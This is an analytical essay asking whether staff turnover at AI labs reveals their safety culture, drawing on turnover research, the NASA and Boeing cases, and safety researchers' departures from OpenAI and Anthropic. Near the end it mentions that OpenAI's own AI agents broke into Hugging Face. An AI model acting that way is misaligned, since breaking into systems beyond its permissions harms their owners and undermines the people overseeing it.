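Because OpenAI changed its vesting rules, existing profiles allow a separate test of whether vesting affects when people leave. If it does, departures should jump just after one year for people hired under the old rule and just after six months for those hired under the six-month rule, with no such jump for people hired since December 2025. If these patterns did not appear, vesting would be a less convincing explanation for retention at OpenAI.

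The analyst would have to count safety staff separately to learn about safety. If departures rose equally among safety staff and everyone else, the shares partly explain the earlier retention rate, which was no particular sign of how staff viewed safety. A larger rise among safety staff would suggest that some had stayed despite their concerns, particularly if they then took similar jobs at other labs or at safety organisations. But safety staff may also be more inclined than others to give their money away or start charities, so the analyst would need to know what they did next.

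Safety teams are small, so this test would detect only large changes in their departures. A lab with 200 safety staff and 10% annual attrition loses about five of them in a normal quarter. Ten or more would leave by chance in only about 3% of quarters, so a doubling would be noticeable, but a rise from five to seven would not. Among 5,000 other employees, a rise of a fifth would be noticeable. Chance doublings would be more common if colleagues followed each other out, as the AlphaFold researchers did.

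## What research on organisations says about culture, safety and leaving

Even if an analyst could remove the effects of pay, shares and growth from a lab's retention rate, she would still need to know whether people tend to leave organisations that handle risk badly. Research on why employees quit goes back about a century, and a few studies have measured safety climate and the wish to leave in the same workplaces. They found a modest link, but the evidence comes mostly from people who face the danger themselves, such as nurses.

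### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms exit and voice come from Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which covers an organisation's customers as well as its members. Voice can be anything from speaking privately to a manager to protesting in public.

Hirschman developed the idea partly from watching Nigeria's railway, which served its customers badly for years despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its strongest critics. The lost revenue mattered little because the government covered the railway's losses. A well-funded AI lab could be in a similar position. If the employees who care most about risk leave first, the lab loses the people most likely to object to its next decision, and it can afford to replace them.

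A loyal employee stays longer after a bad decision, and she argues against it harder if she thinks she can change it. Managers have more reason to listen if they believe she might leave, so speaking up works best when leaving is possible but not too easy.

The theory gives two opposite explanations for low attrition. Staff may raise concerns and see managers act on them, so they have little reason to leave. Or they may have given up on changing anything and stay out of loyalty, habit or a lack of better options. *One Hundred Years of Employee Turnover Theory and Research* (Hom, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes growing interest in these "reluctant stayers", some of whom misbehave at work instead of quitting. Retention rates count both groups the same way, so to tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what concerns staff raised and what managers did about them.

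### What predicts who leaves

In 2000 Rodger Griffeth, Peter Hom and Stefan Gaertner published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of why people quit. It covered about 24,600 people for job satisfaction and 27,500 for commitment to the employer. Mitchell, Holtom and colleagues (2001) note in *Why People Stay* that such attitudes explained only 4–5% of the variation in who left, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.2.

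A correlation of −0.2 is a larger effect than it sounds. If 12% of a lab's staff leave in a year, and we divide the staff into a more satisfied half and a less satisfied half, about 18.5% of the less satisfied half would leave, compared with 5.5% of the more satisfied half. But nearly a quarter of the leavers would come from the more satisfied half, and more than four-fifths of the less satisfied half would stay. Even people who say they intend to quit often don't. In the same meta-analysis, the correlation between intending to quit and quitting was 0.45.

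In 2018, Alex Rubenstein and colleagues published a newer meta-analysis of 57 possible causes of turnover, using data on up to 669,000 people. According to ScienceForWork, a non-profit foundation that summarises research for managers, people were more likely to leave if they felt their employer had treated them unfairly or broken its promises. OpenAI's reported failure to give Leike's team the resources it had promised would be an example of a broken promise. Pay had only a small to moderate effect, though probably few people in these studies had offers like those Meta made in 2025.

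Attitudes are poor predictors of leaving, partly because many people don't leave out of gradual disappointment. In 1994 Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell proposed that departures often begin with a "shock", a jarring event that makes someone think about leaving. Their "unfolding model" describes four routes out of a job, listed below as given in Hom and colleagues' review. The examples from AI labs are invented.

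| What starts the departure | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| An event that triggers an existing plan | An engineer who always meant to start a company leaves once her shares vest |
| An event that conflicts with the employee's values or goals | A manager tells a tester to leave a worrying result out of a report |
| An unexpected job offer | A rival offers a researcher three times his pay |
| Dissatisfaction that builds up without any single event | An engineer tires of long hours, looks around and finds another job |

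Only the tester's departure is clearly about safety. Dissatisfaction over safety could also build up slowly, but so could dissatisfaction over almost anything else.

Hom and colleagues conclude that shocks cause more departures than dissatisfaction does, and that people who leave after a shock do so sooner. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with former employees, who may misremember their reasons for leaving or give more flattering ones. If the model is right, a serious safety dispute at a lab should produce several departures within weeks of a known event.

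Departures also cluster. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) combined 159 studies that measured turnover for whole work units or companies. The strongest predictor it reported was other changes in staff, such as transfers and dismissals, which had a correlation of 0.35 with turnover overall and 0.44 with voluntary turnover. The researchers interpret this as contagion, in which people see colleagues find better jobs and start looking themselves. But a bad year or a reorganisation would also raise transfers, dismissals and resignations together, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that one departure causes another.

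David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter found in the 1980s that employees whose close contacts had quit tended to become more positive about their own jobs, presumably because they had to justify staying. Staff surveyed just after a wave of resignations at an AI lab might therefore report being happier, even if nothing had improved.

Mitchell and colleagues studied what keeps people in a job. They measured "job embeddedness", which combines an employee's links to other people, her fit with the job and the place where she lives, and what she would give up by leaving. It predicted departures better than satisfaction, commitment and job alternatives did on their own.

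Embeddedness confounds comparisons of retention between labs. An engineer at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters can join Anthropic without moving home, changing her children's school or leaving her friends. A researcher at DeepMind in London would have to do all three to work at Anthropic's headquarters. Ties to a place should therefore raise DeepMind's retention compared with OpenAI's, whatever staff at either lab think of their employer's approach to risk.

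### Evidence that culture affects retention

John Sheridan's *Organizational Culture and Employee Retention* (1992) tested whether culture keeps people in their jobs by following 904 graduates who joined six accounting firms over six years. New employees stayed 14 months longer on average at firms with people-oriented cultures, according to the textbook chapter *15.3 Characteristics of Organizational Culture*. The graduates had similar training and did similar work, so differences between occupations cannot explain the gap.

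With only six firms, however, something else the people-oriented firms had in common could have caused the result. The study also looked only at how firms treated their staff, not at how they handled risk. In an accounting firm, the closest equivalent to safety culture would be a willingness to reject a client's misleading accounts even if that meant losing the client. A firm could be fair and supportive to its employees and still approve such accounts.

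In 1991, Charles O'Reilly, Jennifer Chatman and David Caldwell tested whether retention depends on the match between a person's values and the employer's. They asked people to sort value statements by importance and compared each person's ranking with a profile of the firm's culture. Mitchell and colleagues report that people whose values matched the firm's poorly left slightly faster, but only after 20 months in the job.

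If the delay is similar at AI labs, a two-year retention rate is a poor way to detect a clash of values, because the clash would affect the rate only between the twentieth month and the twenty-fourth. The delay may be shorter at labs, where staff have more offers and the work moves faster, but it would still be worth checking whether retention gaps between labs widen in the third and fourth years.

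A much larger analysis from 2022, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Toxic Culture Is Driving the Great Resignation*, ties attrition to culture more directly. Donald Sull, Charles Sull and Ben Zweig used 34 million online profiles to estimate the share of staff who left each of 538 large US employers between April and September 2021, and compared each company with others in its industry. They used software to measure how often, and how positively, 1.4 million reviews on the employer-rating site Glassdoor mentioned each of 172 topics. They then used a machine-learning model to estimate how much each topic helped predict attrition.

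A toxic culture was the best predictor of employees leaving, 10.4 times as powerful as what they wrote about pay. "Toxic" covered disrespect, failure to promote diversity and unethical behaviour. Unethical behaviour is the closest of these to safety, since it would include hiding hazards from customers, but the published result does not separate it from the other two.

The 10.4 figure compares two predictors without showing how strong either is, and the article does not report how accurately the whole model predicts attrition. If pay barely predicts attrition, a predictor ten times as strong may still be weak. Pay may also look weak because the analysis compared companies within industries, where rivals often pay similar salaries. One reader of the article objected that changing employer is the easiest way to get a raise in a tight labour market, and that this was a major cause of the resignations.

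Sull and colleagues counted layoffs and retirements as well as resignations. They argue that this matters little because involuntary departures made up less than a quarter of the total at large companies. But layoffs can lead to both departures and angry reviews, which would make a toxic culture look like a stronger cause of resignations than it is. The three researchers have a commercial interest in the method. Zweig runs Revelio Labs, which supplied the profiles, and the Sulls co-founded the company that made the text-analysis software.

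Their most relevant finding for AI labs is that the more positively employees described innovation at a company, the more likely they were to leave it. Attrition at Nvidia, Tesla and SpaceX was three standard deviations above the average for their industries, and Tesla's staff were 3.8 times as likely to leave as Ford's. The researchers suggest that exciting work often brings long hours and stress. High attrition can therefore accompany a quality that employees admire, which could include a demanding approach to safety.

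Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis gives a more modest estimate of how much culture matters. It measures turnover in whole units and companies, as comparisons between AI labs do. The last column below shows the square of each correlation, which is the share of variation in turnover that the factor statistically accounts for.

| Average view of staff | Correlation with turnover | Share of variation |
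|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the organisation | −0.25 | 6% |
| Cohesion and teamwork | −0.21 | 4% |
| Job satisfaction | −0.13 | 2% |
| Quality of managers | −0.09 | 1% |
| Fairness | −0.08 | 1% |
| Climate and culture | −0.05 | 0.3% |

Climate and culture had the weakest correlation with turnover of the factors compared. The confidence interval ran from −0.10 to just below zero, so the true correlation could be negligible. The category combines studies of many kinds of climate, and the average would hide it if some matter much more than others, as they may. The result still suggests that a company's turnover is a poor guide to its culture in general.

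Even these correlations may be too high. *How robust is our cumulative knowledge on turnover?* re-examined seven meta-analyses for publication bias, which arises when journals publish striking results and leave out dull ones. The bias often affected the results, and a third of the original reviews' practical recommendations did not hold up once the researchers corrected for it and for unusual data points.

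### Why a strong culture keeps its believers

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction–selection–attrition model to explain why people in the same organisation tend to resemble each other. In this model, people apply to organisations whose aims they share, organisations hire applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Anthropic's reported interview question about giving up its AI ambitions is an example of selection.

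The model predicts that any strong culture will keep the people who believe in it, whatever they believe. Take two invented labs. At the cautious lab, 70% of staff want to put safety ahead of speed and 30% want the opposite. At the fast lab the proportions are reversed. At both, people in the majority leave at a rate of 5% a year and people in the minority at 15%. Both labs then have the same attrition:

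0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%

The labs might be equally good places to work, but their safety cultures are very different. An outsider who saw only the two attrition rates would conclude that the labs were alike in both respects.

Attrition at both labs will also fall over time as the minority who disagree with their lab leave, even if nobody becomes more content. If each lab hires new people in the same proportions as its current staff, the majority grows from 70% to 80% in five years and attrition drops from 8% to 7%. At the fast lab, retention would improve while the safety culture got worse.

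Research on who leaves partly supports Schneider. According to ScienceForWork, Rubenstein and colleagues found that employees were more likely to leave the further they were from their organisation's average in age, education, sex, length of service, satisfaction or commitment. None of these is a belief about risk, but engineers who disagree with most of their colleagues about how dangerous their work is would probably feel out of place too.

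Schneider worried that an organisation full of similar people would struggle to adapt when its circumstances changed. The same could happen to a lab that most people would call safety-minded. If everyone who doubted its approach to testing had left or never applied, the lab could have high retention and still miss serious flaws in that approach.

The model also applies to moves between labs. If safety-minded engineers leave OpenAI for Anthropic while engineers who want to move faster go the other way, both labs become more uniform. Any difference in the number moving each way would then depend partly on how many engineers of each kind the two labs started with. Anthropic drew most of its early staff from the AI safety community, so it probably had few people whose views would have suited a rival better. OpenAI had a more mixed staff, so it had more people who might prefer to work elsewhere.

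### Safety climate and the wish to leave

Researchers have mostly studied whether safety climate prevents accidents, with relatively little work on whether it keeps staff. *“Digging Deeper” into the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Turnover Intention* (2020), a study of workers at stone, sand and gravel mines, called the existing research "fairly limited" and found no earlier mining study that covered safety climate, job satisfaction and the intention to leave together.

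Some of the largest samples come from hospitals. In *The effect of hospital safety climate on nurses' turnover intention*, Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,236 nurses in Guangdong, China, between April and June 2025. Nurses who rated their hospital's safety climate higher were less likely to want to leave. The correlation was −0.32, so safety climate accounted for about 10% of the variation in nurses' desire to leave.

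Several features of the survey probably inflate that number. Each nurse answered all the questions at one sitting, so someone who was fed up that day may have rated everything lower, including safety. The researchers tested for this and found that a single factor could account for 47% of the variation in the answers. They considered that acceptable, but it is above the usual 40% guideline. They also recruited nurses through hospital administrators and did not adjust for workload or for violence at work, which 31% of the nurses had experienced in the past year. Heavy workloads and violence would give nurses good reason both to rate safety poorly and to look for another job.

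The questionnaire also covered more than safety in the narrow sense. Its five parts were management support, freedom from obstacles to doing the job, feedback and training, cleanliness, and good communication with little conflict. Most employees would want these things in any workplace. If nurses stay because their managers support them, safety climate scores would be linked to retention even if safety had no separate effect.

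*Workplace demands, resources, and well‐being among police staff working in forensic services* (2025) examined a related measure, psychosocial safety climate, which is how far staff think their employer protects their mental health. Staff who reported a better climate under their overseeing officer were less likely to want to leave, with a standardised effect of −0.28. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.01. The result fits Zohar and Luria's finding that climate varies with supervisors.

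Surveying people twice gives better evidence about cause and effect than surveying them once. *Team climate, intention to leave and turnover among hospital employees* (Kivimäki, Vanhala and colleagues, 2007) reports two surveys of 6,441 Finnish hospital staff, taken two to four years apart. Among staff who did not want to leave at the first survey, those who had rated their team's climate lower were more likely to want to leave by the second. Because the low ratings came first, the wish to leave cannot simply have caused them. But the ratings covered shared goals, participation, attention to quality of work and support for new ideas, none of which is specifically about safety.

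Intending to quit also predicts quitting only imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.45. Multiplying this by the −0.32 correlation found among the Chinese nurses gives a rough estimate of how closely safety climate tracks actual departures. The result is about −0.15, or 2% of the variation. This calculation assumes that safety climate affects departures only through people's intentions and that figures from such different studies can be combined.

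Causation can also run the other way, with departures making a workplace more dangerous. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (2013) combined 48 samples and found a correlation of only −0.03 between turnover and performance overall, but −0.12 for measures of quality and safety. One likely reason is that replacements are inexperienced. Canada's Institute for Work & Health has found that workers in their first month have about three times the risk of serious injury faced by those with more than a year in the job.

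This second direction gives retention some value even if it doesn't indicate what staff believe. A researcher who remembers why a safety test gave misleading results two years ago can stop a colleague from repeating the mistake. If she leaves, the lab loses that knowledge, whether she leaves over safety or because her husband found a job in another city.

### NASA and Boeing

Official investigations offer a rare chance to compare an organisation's staff movement with a detailed account of its safety culture. Two of the best known concern NASA and Boeing, and the safety problems were not clearly visible beforehand in either organisation's staff figures.

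NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam.

NASA's staff were not rushing to leave before the accident. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the shuttle programme had more than twice as many workers over 60 as under 30. That age profile suggests long careers and little hiring. The danger the auditors saw came from years of job cuts, which had left too few qualified people in key areas and signs of fatigue among the remaining staff.

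NASA also ranked first among federal agencies as a place to work, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group that based its ranking on the US government's 2002 survey of federal employees. Someone who treated contented, long-serving staff as a sign of good safety culture would have rated NASA's among the best in the federal government a few months before Columbia's last flight.

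After the accident, NASA hired the consultancy Behavioral Science Technology to assess its culture, and the survey results help explain the contradiction. NASA staff scored relations with colleagues highly, but were less positive about upward communication and about how well the organisation supported them. In Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis, turnover was more than twice as strongly linked to teamwork as to the quality of managers. People may have stayed at NASA because they had good colleagues, even though they found it hard to get bad news to senior managers.

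Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers who wanted the images, wrote but never sent an email calling the decision not to request them wrong and close to irresponsible. In Hirschman's terms, he had tried voice, met resistance and then neither pressed the matter nor left. Attrition and tenure figures would not have shown what he knew.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US House transportation committee investigated and blamed production pressure and a "culture of concealment", among other failings. Boeing's headcount had fallen from about 174,000 at the end of 2012 to about 141,000 at the end of 2017, a period that covered most of the MAX's development. But layoffs, buyouts and retirements all contributed to the fall, and the totals don't show how many engineers resigned or why.

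A 2016 Boeing staff survey gave a much clearer warning. It covered employees who checked the company's aircraft on behalf of the regulator. According to the House committee, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had these results two years before the first crash, but the public did not.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Boeing factory that built the 737, wrote to the head of the programme in June 2018 to warn that exhausted workers were making mistakes and to urge him to halt production. Pierson retired that August, two months before the first crash. In Boeing's attrition figures, his retirement would look like any of thousands of others. His departure was a warning because of his letter, which outsiders learned of only after the crashes.

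After the crashes, turnover may have become a cause of Boeing's problems. The company shrank from about 161,000 people to 141,000 during 2020, then grew to about 171,000 by the end of 2023. So at least 30,000 of its staff, more than one in six, had joined or returned in the previous three years. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not refitted four bolts. A group of experts that reported to the regulator the following month found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

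We cannot draw a general rule from two organisations, especially since we chose them because they had accidents. There may be others where a wave of resignations preceded a disaster, and many where staff left in large numbers and nothing went wrong. But NASA shows that an organisation can have satisfied staff who stay for decades and still have a poor safety culture.

### What applies to AI labs

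The correlations in these studies can be turned into a direct answer to the question people ask about labs, which is whether the one with lower attrition is likely to have the better safety culture. For two organisations picked at random, the chance is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the strength of the correlation, ignoring the minus sign, and the angle is in radians. The formula assumes that attrition and culture both follow bell curves. The probabilities below are calculated from it and do not come from the studies.

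| Source of the correlation | Strength | Chance that lower attrition means better culture |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and culture in units and companies, Hancock and colleagues | 0.05 | 52% |
| Safety climate and leaving, estimated above from the nurses | 0.15 | 55% |
| Safety climate and wanting to leave, Yang and colleagues | 0.32 | 60% |

With a correlation of 0.15, a gap in attrition so wide that only one in twenty pairs of organisations would exceed it raises the chance of guessing correctly from the 50% expected at random to 62%.

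The two figures for nurses are based on differences between individuals. The correlation between whole organisations could be higher, because averaging over many people cancels out their personal reasons for staying or leaving, but Hancock and colleagues' low figure for organisations gives little sign of this. None of these studies covers AI labs, and some features of the labs could make the link stronger.

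Staff attitudes may predict leaving better at AI labs than at hospitals, mainly because lab staff can easily find other work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that attitudes predict leaving better when unemployment is low, because unhappy people can then act on their feelings. An AI researcher with three job offers can leave much more easily than a nurse with a mortgage in a town with one hospital. Many people also joined the labs with strong views about risk, so a careless decision about safety would conflict with their values, and in Lee and Mitchell's model such a conflict can lead people to leave.

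Departures should also prompt further departures at AI labs. Researchers there know each other, share former employers and can follow each other's moves online, so a respected colleague's exit is hard to miss.

The biggest difference between AI labs and the hospitals and mines in these studies is who bears the risk. Nurses who fear violence or infection and miners who distrust the roof can protect themselves by moving to a safer workplace, so their departures are partly self-defence. An AI researcher whose lab releases a dangerous system faces little physical danger at work, and the people it harms are mostly outsiders. Leaving over safety is then an act of conscience, which the studies of hospitals and mines were not designed to measure. The Boeing engineers who designed the 737 MAX are a closer comparison, since most of the people in danger were passengers.

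A researcher who leaves an AI lab is still exposed to any danger large enough to affect everyone. Hirschman used the term "public evils" for harms that people suffer whether or not they belong to the organisation producing them. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, whereas a customer who dislikes a brand of car can simply buy another. Hirschman argued that members of organisations that produce public evils may stay longer as things get worse, because they fear what will happen without them.

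Worried researchers at a careless lab could reason the same way. If enough of them did, the danger would keep attrition among the lab's safety staff low, the opposite of the relationship that studies have found in hospitals.

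## Departures of safety staff and what they reveal

Some worried researchers leave, and several have publicly explained why. Their departures are probably better evidence about safety than the movement of engineers in general, because safety staff see more of the relevant decisions and care more about them. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities knows whether managers read her reports before a launch. If they don't, her job has little point, while a colleague who makes training faster may enjoy his work either way.

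Departures among safety staff are more informative per person than those among ordinary engineers, but there are very few safety staff. Consider a hypothetical lab where 12% of each group leaves every year, and safety concerns cause 2% of the departures among engineers and 40% among safety staff. If the lab becomes careless and safety-related departures double, attrition rises from 12% to 12.24% among engineers and to 16.8% among safety staff. In a safety team of 30, that increase is only one or two extra leavers a year, which could easily be chance.

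### How many safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024

The best-known count of these departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. He put the number of them remaining in August 2024 at about 16.

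The numbers rely on Kokotajlo's word. He had left the company four months earlier and publicly criticized it, though he still had friends there. In a reply that Goldman added a day after publication, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the count. It said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about risk was crucial.

Published names partly support Kokotajlo's count. Goldman lists eight people who left, besides Kokotajlo and the two heads of the Superalignment team, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. William Saunders, another former member of that team, and Cullen O'Keefe, whom Lawfare places on the governance team, bring the total to 13. Kokotajlo may have had a slightly different list in mind, but 14 departures is easy to believe. The starting figure of 30 is harder to check because it depends on whose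 work he regarded as AGI safety. His count also leaves out anyone OpenAI hired for such work during the year, so it measures the loss of experienced staff, not the size of OpenAI's safety effort.

To judge whether 14 departures is a lot, we need to know how many we would expect if nothing unusual had happened. SignalFire put OpenAI's two-year retention rate at 67%. If people leave at a steady rate, 87.5% would remain after eight months, so a group of 30 would lose about four people between January and August.

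Other base rates give similar answers. Zeki's figures imply attrition of about 21% a year at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who later led OpenAI's work on AGI readiness, co-wrote four papers in 2019 and 2020 that give a higher estimate. They had 29 authors at OpenAI, some of whom may appear twice, and only five still worked there in October 2024. That is a loss of about 30% a year over five years, including the departures that led to Anthropic. We calculated the figures in the last column of the table by assuming steady rates of leaving.

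| Source of the base rate | Annual attrition | Expected leavers among 30 in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year retention at OpenAI, SignalFire | 18% | 3.8 |
| Hiring ratio and growth at OpenAI, Zeki | 21% | 4.4 |
| Authors of four OpenAI papers, 2019–2024 | 30% | 6.3 |

Kokotajlo's figure is more than twice the highest of these. If 30 people each had a 12.5% chance of leaving and decided independently, between one and seven would leave about 95% of the time, and 14 or more would leave about one time in 200,000. An error in the size of the group would not explain the difference, because 14 departures would be the expected number only in a group of about 112.

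The 1 in 200,000 figure is still misleading, because these people did not decide independently. Leike resigned a couple of days after Sutskever announced his departure, and OpenAI then dissolved their team and folded its work into broader research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Researchers who lose their manager and team in the same week have to find new roles, and some will find them at other companies.

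Kokotajlo told Goldman that the exits were not "a coordinated thing" and that people were "individually giving up". That rules out a pact, but the exits would be statistically independent only if no shared event had also led people to leave. Suppose that in any eight-month period one team in ten goes through an upheaval that makes half its members leave, on average. A team of 30 would then lose 14 or more people about 7% of the time. Such losses would be uncommon, but an observer following a dozen such teams would expect to see about one.

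The count is therefore good evidence that something happened to OpenAI's safety researchers that did not happen to its staff in general, but weaker evidence of what it was. Lawfare inferred that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, citing Leike's complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute", the processing power its experiments needed. However, a reorganisation can also be an honest attempt to spread safety work across a company, and some of the researchers who stayed moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, according to Goldman.

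OpenAI has repeatedly dissolved specialist teams. It broke up Brundage's AGI readiness team when he left in October 2024, and in February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment. Managers decide whether to close a team, so a closure is more direct evidence of a lab's priorities than an employee's resignation, although the work may have continued elsewhere.

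Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI is "pretty much always leaving", and listed Leike, Brundage and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health. The three left over about a year and a half. Whether that is unusual depends on how many people at OpenAI journalists would call safety leaders, and nobody has published that number. If there were ten, and they left at the company's ordinary rate, we would expect two or three departures in that time. Losing three out of only four would be alarming.

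### The split that led to Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly over safety, but most of OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, stayed. An informal count from public information, made around 2022, found that four of the team's seven members were still at OpenAI and that none had joined Anthropic. At OpenAI's later retention rate, a team of seven would lose about two people in the 20 months or so after the split, so losing three was unremarkable.

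But that count is based only on team names. Dario Amodei had led AI safety work at OpenAI before his promotion to vice-president of research. Daniela Amodei oversaw the safety and policy teams, Chris Olah led research on the inner workings of neural networks, and Tom Henighan worked on technical safety. All four went to Anthropic, as did at least three members of the policy team, including its director, Jack Clark. OpenAI therefore lost zero, four, or at least seven safety staff to Anthropic in the split, depending on how the analyst defines safety staff.

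Kokotajlo's figure of 30 depends just as much on which teams are counted. He chose the teams himself, four years later, and they differ from those in the earlier count, so comparing the two figures cannot show how much faster safety staff were leaving in 2024. The earlier count does show that a dispute over safety can divide a company's leaders while most of the researchers on its alignment team stay.

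### What leavers said and where they went

Career records don't show why people left, but their public statements can. The table groups ten prominent people by the main target of their criticism. The list is not complete, and several people could go in more than one row.

| Main target of criticism | People | Known destinations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jan Leike, William Saunders, David Robinson | Leike went to Anthropic |
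| The whole industry | Steven Adler, Joe Benton, Jacob Coxon | Benton went to METR; Coxon said he was leaving the industry |
| Another motive, or no clear complaint | John Schulman, Miles Brundage, Andrea Vallone, Mrinank Sharma | Schulman and Vallone went to Anthropic; Brundage went into independent policy work |

Leike wrote in May 2024 that a long-running dispute with OpenAI's leaders over priorities had "reached a breaking point". He named safety culture as something that had lost out to products. Saunders said he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI", according to Tangermann in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. He had come to believe that the company was neglecting safety in pursuit of profit.

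Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and gave his reasons in an essay for *The Atlantic*. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he was the main drafter of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. This work probably gave him one of the closest views of how the company prepared for a release.

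A safety staffer who quit OpenAI complained that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that the staffer wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He also called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. That fits Schein's account of culture, in which the trouble lies in assumptions a whole group shares. A belief that OpenAI can always fix mistakes after a launch would be such an assumption, and it would have served the company well for years.

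OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. A week later, Robinson told Simon that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

**Complaints about the industry.** Adler, who led safety research for product launches at OpenAI, left in late 2024 after four years. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes him calling the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble". He argued that even a lab that wants to act responsibly has to hurry because others can cut corners to catch up.

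Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates several companies' AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that this "is not about one particular company". He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. Josh Engels similarly moved to METR from Google DeepMind. Choosing an evaluator over a rival lab is consistent with concern about the industry, but where someone goes is weaker evidence of motive than a written explanation.

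Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was not safety staff in the sense used here. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his account, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". His earlier move from OpenAI to Anthropic would count in Anthropic's favour in a flow ratio. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that he was leaving the industry.

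**Other motives.** Goldman's list of leavers includes Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment research. He said publicly that a lack of support for that work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. About six months later he left Anthropic for the start-up Thinking Machines. Brundage wanted independence and more freedom to publish, although he also wrote that no leading lab was ready for AGI. Vallone joined Anthropic in January 2026, apparently without criticising OpenAI in public.

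Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) reported that he gave no reason for leaving but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". That could be a criticism of Anthropic or a remark about people in general. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been in charge of safety at the company.

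People's motives for leaving can also be hard to classify even when they explain them. One researcher who left OpenAI later wrote that distrust of its leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but that its safety policies were not. Whether this counts as a complaint about safety culture depends on how broadly we define the term, but it probably includes whether staff trust what leaders tell them about risk.

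Only complaints specific to one employer help much in comparing labs. Adler's and Benton's reasons for leaving apply to every company in the race, so counting Adler's departure against OpenAI and Benton's against Anthropic would add nothing to a ranking. The complaints about OpenAI are stronger evidence, mainly because Leike and Robinson, who had different jobs and left more than two years apart, both described a company whose pace of product launches crowded out care. None of the ten made a comparably specific complaint about Anthropic.

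That difference is some evidence against OpenAI, but it is weaker than it looks because OpenAI was the larger company for most of this period, so more people could leave it. The table also lists nobody from Meta, but we can't count that in Meta's favour without knowing how many safety researchers it employs, because a lab with few safety staff can have only a few departures.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

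In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. These dismissals need to be explained separately from resignations because they were the company's choice.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Early reports said the alleged breach included sharing material with an outside AI safety organisation (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, 2026).

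The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents at the company Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

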